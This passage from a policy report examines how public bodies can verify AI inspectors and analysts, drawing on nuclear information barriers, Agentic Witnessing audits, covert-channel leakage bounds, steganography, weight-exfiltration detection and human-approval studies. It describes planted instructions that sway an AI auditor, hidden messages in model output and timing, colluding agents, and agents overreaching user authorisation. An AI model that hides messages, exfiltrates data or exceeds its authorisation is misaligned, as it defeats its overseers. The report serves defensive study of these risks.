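The model can similarly flag passages by returning only the document and line numbers, which a separate program uses to copy out the text. The official then reads the bank's own words and cannot be misled by an invented quotation, although the model still chooses which passages to show. This method doesn't suit the inspector, because the verifier has no right to read the code.

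Checking the meaning of free prose requires a person or another model. Duddu and He used a second model to screen answers in their protected environment, which removed many but not all leaks.

### Information barriers in warhead verification

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead has to convince inspectors that a sealed container holds one, but a full reading of the radiation from the container could reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a combination of equipment and procedures that lets an instrument take the reading but shows inspectors only an agreed result, usually a green or red light.

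*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to decide which light comes on. In the *template* method, the instrument compares its readings with those from a reference warhead and reports whether they match. In the *attribute* method, it checks whether its readings fall within agreed ranges. The AVNG, an instrument that Russian scientists built in Sarov, checked three attributes, according to *Testing the AVNG*: whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

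A very tight range would let inspectors work out the secret value almost exactly, while a loose one would make it easier to pass off another radioactive object as a warhead. A verifier writing questions for an AI inspector faces much the same choice, since a specific question can reveal more and a vague one is easier to satisfy.

Neither side can simply trust the light. The host worries that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the host's checks *certification* and the inspectors' checks *authentication*. These are hard to do together. As MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out, a barrier that hides the secret also hides evidence that could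 confirm the host's declaration. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. They propose this procedure:

1. Both sides design the instrument together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. At home, they can test that copy however they like, for example to see whether it matches the design.
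5. Both sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The random choice makes cheating risky. Suppose the host secretly alters *k* of *n* copies, and the inspectors take *m* copies home and always recognise an altered one. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered copy and take home clean ones, which has probability

(*k*/*n*) × C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten copies and one taken home, the host's best chance is about 28%, which it gets by altering five. If the inspectors take three home, it falls to about 13%. MacArthur and colleagues caution that guarding all the copies could be cumbersome and expensive.

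Testing alone is not enough, because the instrument could contain what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", which would make it work properly in tests and give false results in real use. Inspectors can X-ray a circuit and compare it with a trusted copy. With an AI inspector, they can check that the model's fingerprint matches the agreed model's, but this doesn't rule out a switch that was already in the agreed model.

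### What the joint trials found

Russian scientists demonstrated the AVNG to American observers in June 2009. It had an open mode that displayed the full measurements and a secure mode that showed only the lights. The computer that took the measurements could not receive a signal about which mode was on, so good results in open mode were also evidence that it worked in secure mode. The Russians tested it on plutonium samples whose properties American experts had confirmed from earlier test data.

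The observers could not enter the secure area, so they followed events by telephone from a conference room and watched a video of the day's work each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they phoned and asked the operators to smile and wave, and they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. They also chose which sample the operators measured next. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues report in *AVNG Authentication Features* that these steps increased the observers' confidence, but that such methods will not generally produce certainty.

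In the same month, Britain and Norway tested a barrier they had designed together at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The instrument correctly confirmed the material all four times they used it. But a green light showed only that the container held the declared type of material, and the inspectors could not prove that the object was the bomb the host had declared. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls this the "initialization problem". The exercise also skipped authenticating the equipment the host supplied.

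An AI inspector faces the same problem with the code that a developer brings into a guarded room.

The two countries later tested their instrument on real plutonium. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, still describes the instrument as a research tool and mentions several obstacles to using it in real inspections.

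As of April 2026, no treaty had used such an instrument, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Part of the reason is political: the Trilateral Initiative, a project by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, lost momentum before it had settled how to authenticate the equipment. There is also a technical problem. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, note that all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor, which is hard for inspectors to trust. They are developing a reprogrammable chip with fewer unnecessary functions. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* suggests that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret readings and the inspectors supply its program.

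*10 at 10* (European Leadership Network, 2024) reports that a research partnership on disarmament verification, made up of 30 countries and the European Union, has proposed paying more attention to methods without information barriers. This should worry anyone hoping for an AI inspector in a treaty soon, since a language model is far more complex than a radiation detector.

### Agentic Witnessing

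Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing, published in April 2026, applies a similar idea to code and could in principle work for other documents. An audit goes like this:

1. The prover starts the auditor in an enclave and gives it a signed ticket. The ticket limits how many questions the verifier may ask (40, for example, which caps the leak at about 80 bits a session) and how many requests the auditor may make to the prover for each question (perhaps 50).
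2. The prover gives the auditor a signed list with a fingerprint of every file. The auditor stops if a file no longer matches its fingerprint.
3. The verifier's own AI breaks a broad question into small true-or-false ones. It chooses each one after seeing the previous answer.
4. The auditor lists, searches and reads the files through software that the prover runs.
5. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error, without giving the verifier a reason.
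6. The prover countersigns the result, and the verifier receives a signed certificate for that answer.

The auditor and the prover also build a shared transcript. It starts with a fingerprint, H₀, computed from the file list and the ticket. After each request *q*ᵢ from the auditor and reply *a*ᵢ from the prover, both compute

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

and sign it. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an earlier message without changing every fingerprint after it. At the end, the auditor encrypts the full transcript and its reasoning so that only the prover can open them. The prover can then use them as evidence in court.

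Rowstron checked the design with two automated verification tools. They confirmed that if the prover plants instructions and the verifier accepts the verdict, the signed transcript includes those instructions. This guarantee covers only the messages, not the quality of the model's judgment.

The 21 audits of research code each took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the outside model. Each audit began with five broad questions, which the verifier's AI turned into 23 to 54 small ones. A limit of 40 small questions per audit would have stopped seven of the 21 early, so a body would need to set the limit to suit the task.

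Two of the broad questions were whether the code did what its accompanying paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were yes. The other five seemed correct when Rowstron looked at them; one project, for example, lacked the phone software its paper described. With a mismatched paper, all 42 answers were no, but this is a fairly easy test because two papers chosen at random usually describe very different programs. Rowstron also ran a harder test by auditing the prototype itself. A draft of its paper described question limits that the code did not yet have, and the system correctly reported that they were missing.

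The other three questions concerned only the code and were more subjective. Of their 63 verdicts, 18 (29%) changed between the two runs. (Rowstron puts the share below 20%, which fits only if the total includes the questions about the paper.) Eight of the changes concerned whether the cryptography was correct, six whether the code was complete and tested, and four whether it was of production quality. The auditor may not have caused all of the changes, since the verifier's AI could ask different small questions in each run. Rowstron suggests asking for probabilities instead of a single word, which would at least show which verdicts were close.

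Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand, but also gave the coding assistant Gemini CLI full access to each project, its paper and the verdicts. It agreed with every answer about the papers and objected to 11 of the other 63. Its agreement is only weak evidence, because it ran on the same model as the auditor and could see the auditor's verdicts.

The assistant's objections are more useful, because some of them point to problems with the form of the answer. The audits judged the cryptography incorrect in three projects where the assistant found none. None of the auditor's four permitted words means "does not apply", and a governance body should probably add that option. In another case, the system rated a project as complete and of prototype quality although, according to the assistant, its source files were empty. The same audit had already found that this code did not do what its paper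 described, but the system did not carry findings over from one question to the next.

Besides the emulated enclave and the outside model mentioned earlier, the main weakness is that the prover could still sway the auditor with planted text. The prover has to plant it before the audit begins, and the verifier can ask whether the files contain such instructions. But if the attack works, the verifier receives a clean certificate, and the evidence of cheating is in a transcript only the prover can open.

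A domestic regulator with grounds for suspicion could ask a court to order the prover to open a transcript, but a treaty body might have neither the grounds nor a court. The two sides could instead agree in advance that a reviewer they both trust will open a random sample of transcripts.

### When the answer does not fit a form

Suppose the briefing analyst notices that three banks are selling the same doubtful property loans to one another. Each sells them a few days before its reporting date, so the loans never appear in any bank's year-end accounts. If an official asked whether any one bank's accounts were accurate, the answer would probably be yes, and each bank might receive a good score. A fixed form would have no field for this trick unless someone had already thought of it. A list of flagged passages would show three ordinary sales, and an official might not see why they mattered.

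To explain the problem, the analyst has to describe the order of the sales, say why the dates matter, and mention any innocent explanation, which requires prose. The regulator may also have to give the banks its reasons for opening an investigation, and a score would not be enough.

The regulator can still limit how much prose it receives. It could have the analyst complete a fixed form for each of the forty banks and write an explanation only where the form is inadequate. Each claim in the explanation would carry a page reference, and a separate program would copy the cited passage next to the claim. The explanations would go to a few named officials, while the forms could go to more of the staff. Once officials had confirmed the loan trick, they could add a question about it to next year's form.

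The regulator can use closed cases to test how much it needs the prose. One group of officials would receive the full briefing and another only the completed form, and both would decide which banks to inspect. If the groups chose equally well, the regulator could drop the prose for that type of case. The test should include some unusual cases, because a form will look adequate if every case involves a problem its designers already knew about.

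## Measuring how much a narrow answer can leak

A yes or a no reveals less than a page of prose, but a prover deciding how many questions to allow needs a more exact measure. Information theory gives an upper limit on what a set of answers can reveal, and both sides can calculate that limit before an inspection starts.

### Bits and the basic limit

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of remaining possibilities, so *n* bits can single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Singling out one of *N* possibilities takes log₂(*N*) bits. For example, singling out one of 8 possibilities takes log₂(8) = 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

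Suppose the inspector gives *K* answers and picks each from *A* permitted options. Two answers with four options each can form 4 × 4 = 16 different sequences, and *K* answers can form *A*ᴷ. Even if someone has secretly programmed the inspector to send the verifier coded messages, it can't send more different messages than there are sequences. The answers therefore carry at most

log₂(*A*ᴷ) = *K* × log₂(*A*) bits.

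This still holds if the verifier chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, because the answers still form one of the same sequences.

An honest inspection usually reveals less than the maximum, because the verifier can guess many of the answers in advance. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, an answer carries −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ) bits on average. A verifier who is already 95% sure of a yes learns about 0.29 bits on average. The prover still has to plan for the maximum, because a dishonest verifier would ask questions whose answers it could not predict.

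### Forty questions with four answers

In Agentic Witnessing, the design for an AI auditor in an enclave, each answer is one of four words and so carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits. The answers to forty questions carry at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a verifier could not reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key in one session. This seems right, since a verifier who had learned 80 bits of the key would still face 2¹⁷⁶ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try.

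Shorter secrets are less safe. Many systems use 128-bit keys. If 80 bits of such a key leaked, about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) possibilities would remain, and one powerful computer could try them all within days. An 80-bit leak could also reveal three eight-digit bank account numbers.

Leaks also add up over several sessions. Four sessions can leak up to 320 bits, more than the 256-bit key. The simplest attack Rowstron describes is to ask whether the first bit of the key is 1, then the second, and so on. At one bit per question, this would take seven sessions. Four would be enough only if the verifier could get the auditor to use all four possible answers as a code. Since the auditor keeps no memory between sessions, the prover has to keep count through the signed tickets it issues.

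Seemingly small design changes also affect the limit. The longest audit that used the right paper took 54 questions, whose answers could carry 108 bits. Adding a fifth answer, "does not apply", would raise the limit for 40 questions from 80 bits to about 93. Allowing more questions or adding an answer may be worthwhile, but the prover should know how much more information each change could leak.

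The prover can easily protect encryption keys by removing them from the code before the inspection, or by replacing them afterwards so that any leaked key is useless. It can't do this with a design or a trading strategy.

### What the count leaves out

The 80-bit limit covers only the auditor's choice of words. A verifier also sees how long each answer takes, so timing can act as a covert channel. If the verifier could reliably tell eight different delays apart, each answer would carry three extra bits, and 40 answers could carry 200 bits instead of 80.

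Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. At 20 minutes each, 40 answers would take more than 13 hours. A shorter interval would probably do, since the small questions in the audits with the right papers averaged between about 50 seconds and a little over two minutes. At five minutes each, 40 answers would take three hours and 20 minutes. If the auditor did not finish in time, it would have to answer "error", which the 80 bits already allow for.

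Rowstron also expects that when the model is hosted elsewhere, varying network delays will blur any timing signal. Random delays reduce how much information timing can carry. But an inspector working between rival states would probably run its model locally, where Rowstron considers the timing risk higher.

The verifier also receives a signed certificate for every answer, and a signature can carry a hidden message. This problem first came up in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Researchers then discovered that such signatures could contain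 hidden information that nobody could detect, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

At first these channels could hide only a couple of bits. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) showed that several signature schemes could carry as much hidden information as open. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At 200 bits each, 40 certificates could hide 8,000 bits, a hundred times the limit for the answers themselves.

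Someone would have to tamper with the signing program to do this. Both sides can read the auditor's published code and use remote attestation to check that this code is running. The auditor also uses a signature scheme that gives an honest signer no choice over the signature, although nobody can tell from a signature alone whether the signer followed the scheme. So the prover is probably safe from this leak, but its safety depends on the code and the enclave, not on the 80-bit calculation.

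At the end of a session, the verifier also gets a copy of the auditor's full report, which only the prover can decrypt. The copy's size still shows roughly how much the auditor read, unless the software pads it to a standard length. The verifier can keep the copy for decades and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption. Sending the verifier only a fingerprint of the report would be safer, and would be enough to check the original in a dispute.

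A security proof covers only the channels its model includes. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental secure system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula rule. Its designer then explained that a program handling secrets could still signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. Before relying on a figure such as 80 bits, a prover should list everything that reaches the verifier, including the size and timing of each message.

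### A single bit can do great harm

The limit measures the amount of information, regardless of how much damage it could do. One bit can reveal whether a state is cheating on a treaty. The inspector is there to reveal that bit, but a verifier could use another yes-or-no question to learn whether the code controls a weapon or whether a particular company helped write it. Eighty bits about the neatness of the code's comments would do far less harm.

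So the prover needs some control over the subject of the questions as well as their number. Rowstron suggests an optional rule under which the prover approves each question before the auditor starts work on it. The prover would then see what the verifier suspects, though, and could refuse the questions that worry it most. Agreeing on the full list beforehand would avoid arguments during the inspection. The makers of the AVNG radiation instrument did something similar when they limited it to three fixed properties of plutonium. But a fixed list would prevent the verifier from following up on a surprising answer, which it can do under Rowstron's design.

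The briefing analyst has the same problem with a different kind of secret. If word got out that a regulator plans to inspect a certain bank this week, that fact alone could start a run on the bank.

### Choosing among equally good answers

A fixed form can leak information even when every entry on it is correct. Suppose the briefing analyst has to name the main concern about a bank, and five of the listed concerns fit equally well, so an honest analyst might pick any of them. If someone has tampered with the system, it could use its choice to signal a number from one to five to an accomplice who sees the form.

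A choice among *M* equally acceptable answers can carry up to log₂(*M*) bits. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, points out that shrinking or simplifying the output doesn't remove this leak if the choice remains. Ten fields with five defensible values each allow 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 23 bits. If the analyst may list forty banks in any order, the order alone can carry about 159 bits, nearly twice the limit for a 40-question inspection.

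Any figure for free prose depends on how many interchangeable wordings we assume it has. Suppose one word in ten has a single equally good alternative, and each choice is independent. A 1,000-word briefing then contains 100 such choices and can carry 100 bits of hidden information. With four equally good wordings for each choice, it can carry 200. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking output is called *steganography*. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), existing methods can hide almost as much information in a language model's text as the text's unpredictability allows.

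An official reading such a briefing would see nothing wrong with it, because every sentence could be accurate and well written. (An answer can also be permitted and still mislead its reader, but that is a separate problem.)

### Ways to close the gaps

Each of the following measures closes some channels and leaves others open.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One permitted format | Choices of order, spelling, optional fields and extra decimal places | Choices of content |
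| Outside randomness to break ties | The model's choice among answers that a rule treats as equal | Choices the rule does not recognise as ties |
| Rounding | Small differences in scores and amounts | The choice of rounded value, especially near a boundary |
| Fixed response times | Signals in the delay | Everything in the answer itself |
| A lifetime budget | Slow leaks over many sessions | The harm that one permitted answer can do |
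| Recomputation by a second system | Changes that tampered software makes to the output | Leaks that come from the approved model itself |

A *canonical* format, as programmers call it, allows only one way to write any given content. Ordinary software can enforce it by sorting the banks alphabetically, putting the fields in a set order and rejecting any field not on the list. The reader loses almost nothing, so a body should probably do this first.

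Breaking ties is harder. If the analyst finds five concerns equally serious, a public random number could decide which one appears on the form, as long as nobody involved can influence the number or redraw until a convenient one comes up. A fixed rule, such as taking the first concern on the list, would also work if both sides had agreed on it. Either way, something other than the model has to decide what counts as a tie. Otherwise tampered software could rate one concern slightly more serious than the rest and so still choose which one to report.

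Rounding is most useful for scores. A score from 0 to 100 can carry about 6.7 bits, while a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" can carry about 1.6. For forty banks, rounding scores to these ratings reduces the limit from about 266 bits to about 63, but the official loses the finer ranking.

A lifetime budget should apply to the secret itself. If each verifier had a separate budget, two verifiers could pool their answers, and if the budget restarted with each new version of the code, it would not count what had already leaked about secrets the versions share. But inspections may continue for many years, and four 80-bit sessions a year could leak up to 3,200 bits in a decade.

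The parties could make the budget last longer by moving the verifier's AI into the protected area as well. Rowstron's audits used dozens of small questions from this AI to settle five broad ones. If only the five broad answers came out, each with four options, an audit could leak at most 10 bits through them. Ten years of quarterly audits could then leak at most 400 bits this way. The prover would have to let a program written by the verifier into the protected area, so both sides would need to inspect it first. The verifier would also no longer see the small answers, which might have helped it judge how reliable the verdict was.

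### Repeating the computation on a second system

A body can also have a second, trusted system repeat the model's work and look for differences. A language model chooses each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. If the first system records its seed, a second system running the same model with the same seed and input should choose nearly the same tokens. Software that changed the wording to carry a message would produce a mismatch. Checking takes less computing time than writing because the second system can examine every position in a finished text at once.

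Honest systems sometimes disagree too, because of the same rounding errors that make it hard to repeat a computation in a guarded room. The checking system therefore has to accept more than one token in some places. Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a limit on hidden information. If the checker would accept *a*ₜ different tokens at position *t*, the whole text can hide at most

Σ log₂(*a*ₜ) bits.

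A position with only one acceptable token can't carry hidden information. In experiments, rounding errors left more than one token acceptable at about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those positions, a text of 1,000 tokens could hide about 20 bits. This is a simplified estimate, since an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open.

The checks were meant to stop someone who had taken over a company's server from smuggling out the model's weights in ordinary replies. For one model with 30 billion parameters, checking cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount. In one example, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The result assumes that the attacker cannot use timing or other side channels, that nobody has tampered with the second system, and that the attacker cannot predict which replies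 it will check.

A delay of that length is a good defence for a large file such as a model's weights, but a public body's secrets are often far smaller. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that combines weak evidence from many replies. They set its chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, assuming the honest replies used to set it up were typical of later ones. Across four models, it raised no false alarms and detected the easier kind of leak after a median of 6 to 14 replies. But it failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 replies.

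Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such a low leak rate could hinder the bulk theft of weights but would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 1,000-token briefing could hide 30 bits, and nine briefings could hide a 256-bit key. The alarm always caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token on one model but always missed a slightly faster leak on another. A regulator would have to test such an alarm on its own model and computers.

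A more basic limitation is that recomputation can't detect a leak that the approved model itself produces. It only checks whether the output came from that model, and the second copy will produce the same leak. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. A fixed format and a lifetime budget still help, because they restrict the output whatever the cause of the leak.

### Tailor's protocol

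Om Tailor's work, a preprint by a single author published in March 2026, combines several of these measures. It concerns AI agents that send one another messages and might be secretly cooperating. A message takes effect only if a small checking program accepts it. The program works in roughly this way:

1. It puts the message, with any request to use a tool, into the one permitted format.
2. It confirms that the message follows the current rules and uses the agreed public random number.
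3. It checks that the message follows on from the previous accepted one, so that nobody can change or replay an earlier message.
4. It checks that the content stays within the permitted categories.
5. It verifies a proof or a hardware report that the message came from the permitted inputs by the agreed steps.
6. It rejects the message if any check fails, and records the reason.

Tailor proves a limit on the total leakage, which in simplified form is

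total leakage ≤ Σ (*C*ₜ + *R*ₜ).

Here *C*ₜ is how much the permitted content of message *t* can leak, and *R*ₜ is a declared maximum for leaks through channels that the checks do not fully close, such as timing or actions in the outside world. The proof assumes the declared figures are high enough, so a designer who underestimates the timing channel will get a limit that is too low.

In the strictest tests, which used tightly controlled, artificial tasks, a program trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing, and the estimated leakage was 0.0636 bits. The agents' usefulness stayed at or above 0.886 on a scale where 1 is best. In broader tests with small open models, the lowest usefulness score was 0.434. The recovery program beat guessing by about 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation, where agents have many acceptable plans, but by only about 2 points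 on summaries. The result for summaries is mildly encouraging for a briefing analyst, although a regulator's briefing involves more judgment than a short summary.

Tailor also tested an attacker that kept adjusting its code to get more information through. The program for recovering that information did at most 5 percentage points better than guessing, yet the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the recovery rate may be low partly because the recovery program was weak.

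It is also unclear how much the proofs contribute. In a comparison of simpler defences, the recovery program beat guessing by 31.5 percentage points with ordinary messages but did no better than guessing with a fixed form alone. The form also had the highest usefulness score of the defences compared, at 0.900. Tailor argues that proofs give stronger assurance against more capable attackers, which is plausible, but this comparison does not show it. A public body could start with the fixed form and add proofs if its opponents were likely to be sophisticated.

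When the system proved every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds. For 40 answers that comes to about 18 minutes, which an inspection could easily accommodate. When the system proved only about one message in six, the median delay for the unproved messages was about a third of a millisecond.

### How much leakage to accept

The US Defense Department had to answer this question in the 1980s, when it wrote criteria for computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. In its guidelines, the department classed covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings, but advised that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. It tolerated slow channels because closing them often slowed the computer for legitimate users.

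The figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Millen notes that these were teletype machines, and that engineers later found nearly unavoidable hardware channels carrying thousands of bits per second. The thresholds were never binding, but the criteria required the makers of more secure systems to look for covert channels, and *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), from the National Computer Security Center, set out good practice for doing so. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had used such a channel maliciously, but Millen reports that Bob Morris said yes when asked at a workshop.

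Limiting the rate of a leak gives little protection to a small secret. At one bit per second, the 512-bit key in Millen's example would leak in under nine minutes. The eighty bits of answers in Agentic Witnessing, spread over a one-hour audit, average about 0.02 bits per second. That rate would meet even the strictest of the Defense Department's thresholds, but the answers could still reveal most of a 128-bit key. An inspector therefore needs a limit on the total amount it can reveal, based on the smallest secret that the prover cannot replace.

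A limit on the total information released would not suit the briefing analyst, because a few pages of prose can carry more information than a whole inspection. The regulator would do better to control who sees the briefings. A hidden message does no harm if it reaches only officials who are already allowed to read the filings behind it. The danger is that a briefing's contents reach other people, for example when the regulator publishes it or sends a bank the reasons for an investigation.

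Rewording the text first may not help much. In Tailor's comparison, paraphrasing reduced the recovery program's advantage only from 31.5 to 24.1 percentage points, presumably because much of the hidden information was in the choice of content. The regulator would be safer if an official went back to the filings, decided which facts the bank needed, and wrote the letter without copying from the briefing.

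## Making human approval count

A fixed format does not make an answer correct, so public bodies usually rely on an official's sign-off to catch mistakes. The protection this gives depends on what the official is approving, because "sign-off" can mean at least three different jobs.

### Actions, plans and finished analyses

One job is approving single actions, such as each database query or letter from the briefing analyst. The official needs to know what the action would change or reveal, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the task needs it. A routine query may take only seconds to judge, but an agent can produce hundreds in a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a request to export one table of cash figures looks harmless to an official who doesn't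 know which tables the analyst has already exported.

An official can instead approve a plan before the work starts. The briefing analyst would propose which banks to compare, which filings to open and what to leave out. Judging the plan might take an hour, and the official would need to know enough about banking to notice a missing step, but not how to read database commands. The analyst can still carry out a good plan badly, and something it finds halfway through may make the plan obsolete.

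The most demanding job is adopting a finished analysis, which means answering for it as if one had written it. This takes hours, because the official has to open the cited pages, recalculate some of the figures, consider innocent explanations, and look at some of the banks that the briefing does not mention. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) warns that a model's errors, including invented sources and figures, can be hard to detect because the text is so fluent. It also warns that officials who leave analysis and drafting to models may lose those skills. An official who can no longer analyse a filing without help is poorly placed to check a model's analysis well enough to answer for it.

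The foreign verifier can't adopt the AI inspector's verdict in this sense because its officials aren't allowed to see the code. They can approve the questions beforehand and decide what to do about the answers.

### Approving every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of action-by-action approval. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

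Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many requests in a row stop reading them. But testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

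The setting was artificial, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that the classifier would replace most permission requests. It reports that business customers using the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. In a separate comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen which mode to use, and another model graded the harm.

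Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports less favourable figures for an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. That post calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

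Programming is also very different from policy work. The test command was clearly dangerous, whereas a regulator's official might need to notice that an accurate figure comes from the wrong year. That is probably harder, but the official would know the subject and have more time. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how officials would do, but it does show that a regulator cannot rely on human approval as a safeguard without testing the people who give it.

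An independent experiment gave a better result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action let through 40.3% of those seven. They had only 18 requests to consider, and each request described what the action would do. An automated reviewer did no better, letting through about 46%.

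Other participants in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. Most of their rules only required the agent to ask, and they then approved most of its requests. Reducing the number of requests did not by itself make people more careful.

Human approval can fail when requests are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval request did not explain enough. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

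An attacker could exploit the approval process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A bank could put enough oddities in its filing to make the briefing analyst raise dozens of trivial warnings, hoping that the official skims over the important one.

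### Do people review plans more carefully?

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which seems likely. But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Most individual commands are harmless, so it may be correct to reject few of them, and a user can reject a good plan because they prefer a different one.

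A better test is to put known errors into the plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the work, one group had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

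People asked about the assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people asked about a changed step accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither kind of question was clearly better than none. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the questions about a changed step more helpful. A regulator therefore can't rely on a compulsory question to make reviewers careful, and its staff's opinion of the question would be a poor guide to whether it works.

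Approving plans still seems a better use of an official's time than approving commands. One plan covers many actions, and a banking supervisor is more likely to notice that a plan leaves out a subsidiary's accounts than to understand a database query.

### Officials who receive advice

The main worry about adopting an analysis is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

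Few experiments have studied officials. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

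In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These shares include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between participants. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it probably overstates how much participants distrusted the AI.

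These numbers are encouraging for a body that trains its staff, but the task was easier to check than a briefing. The experiment also did not test whether people notice when the AI leaves something out, which is the error an official reading a briefing is least likely to catch.

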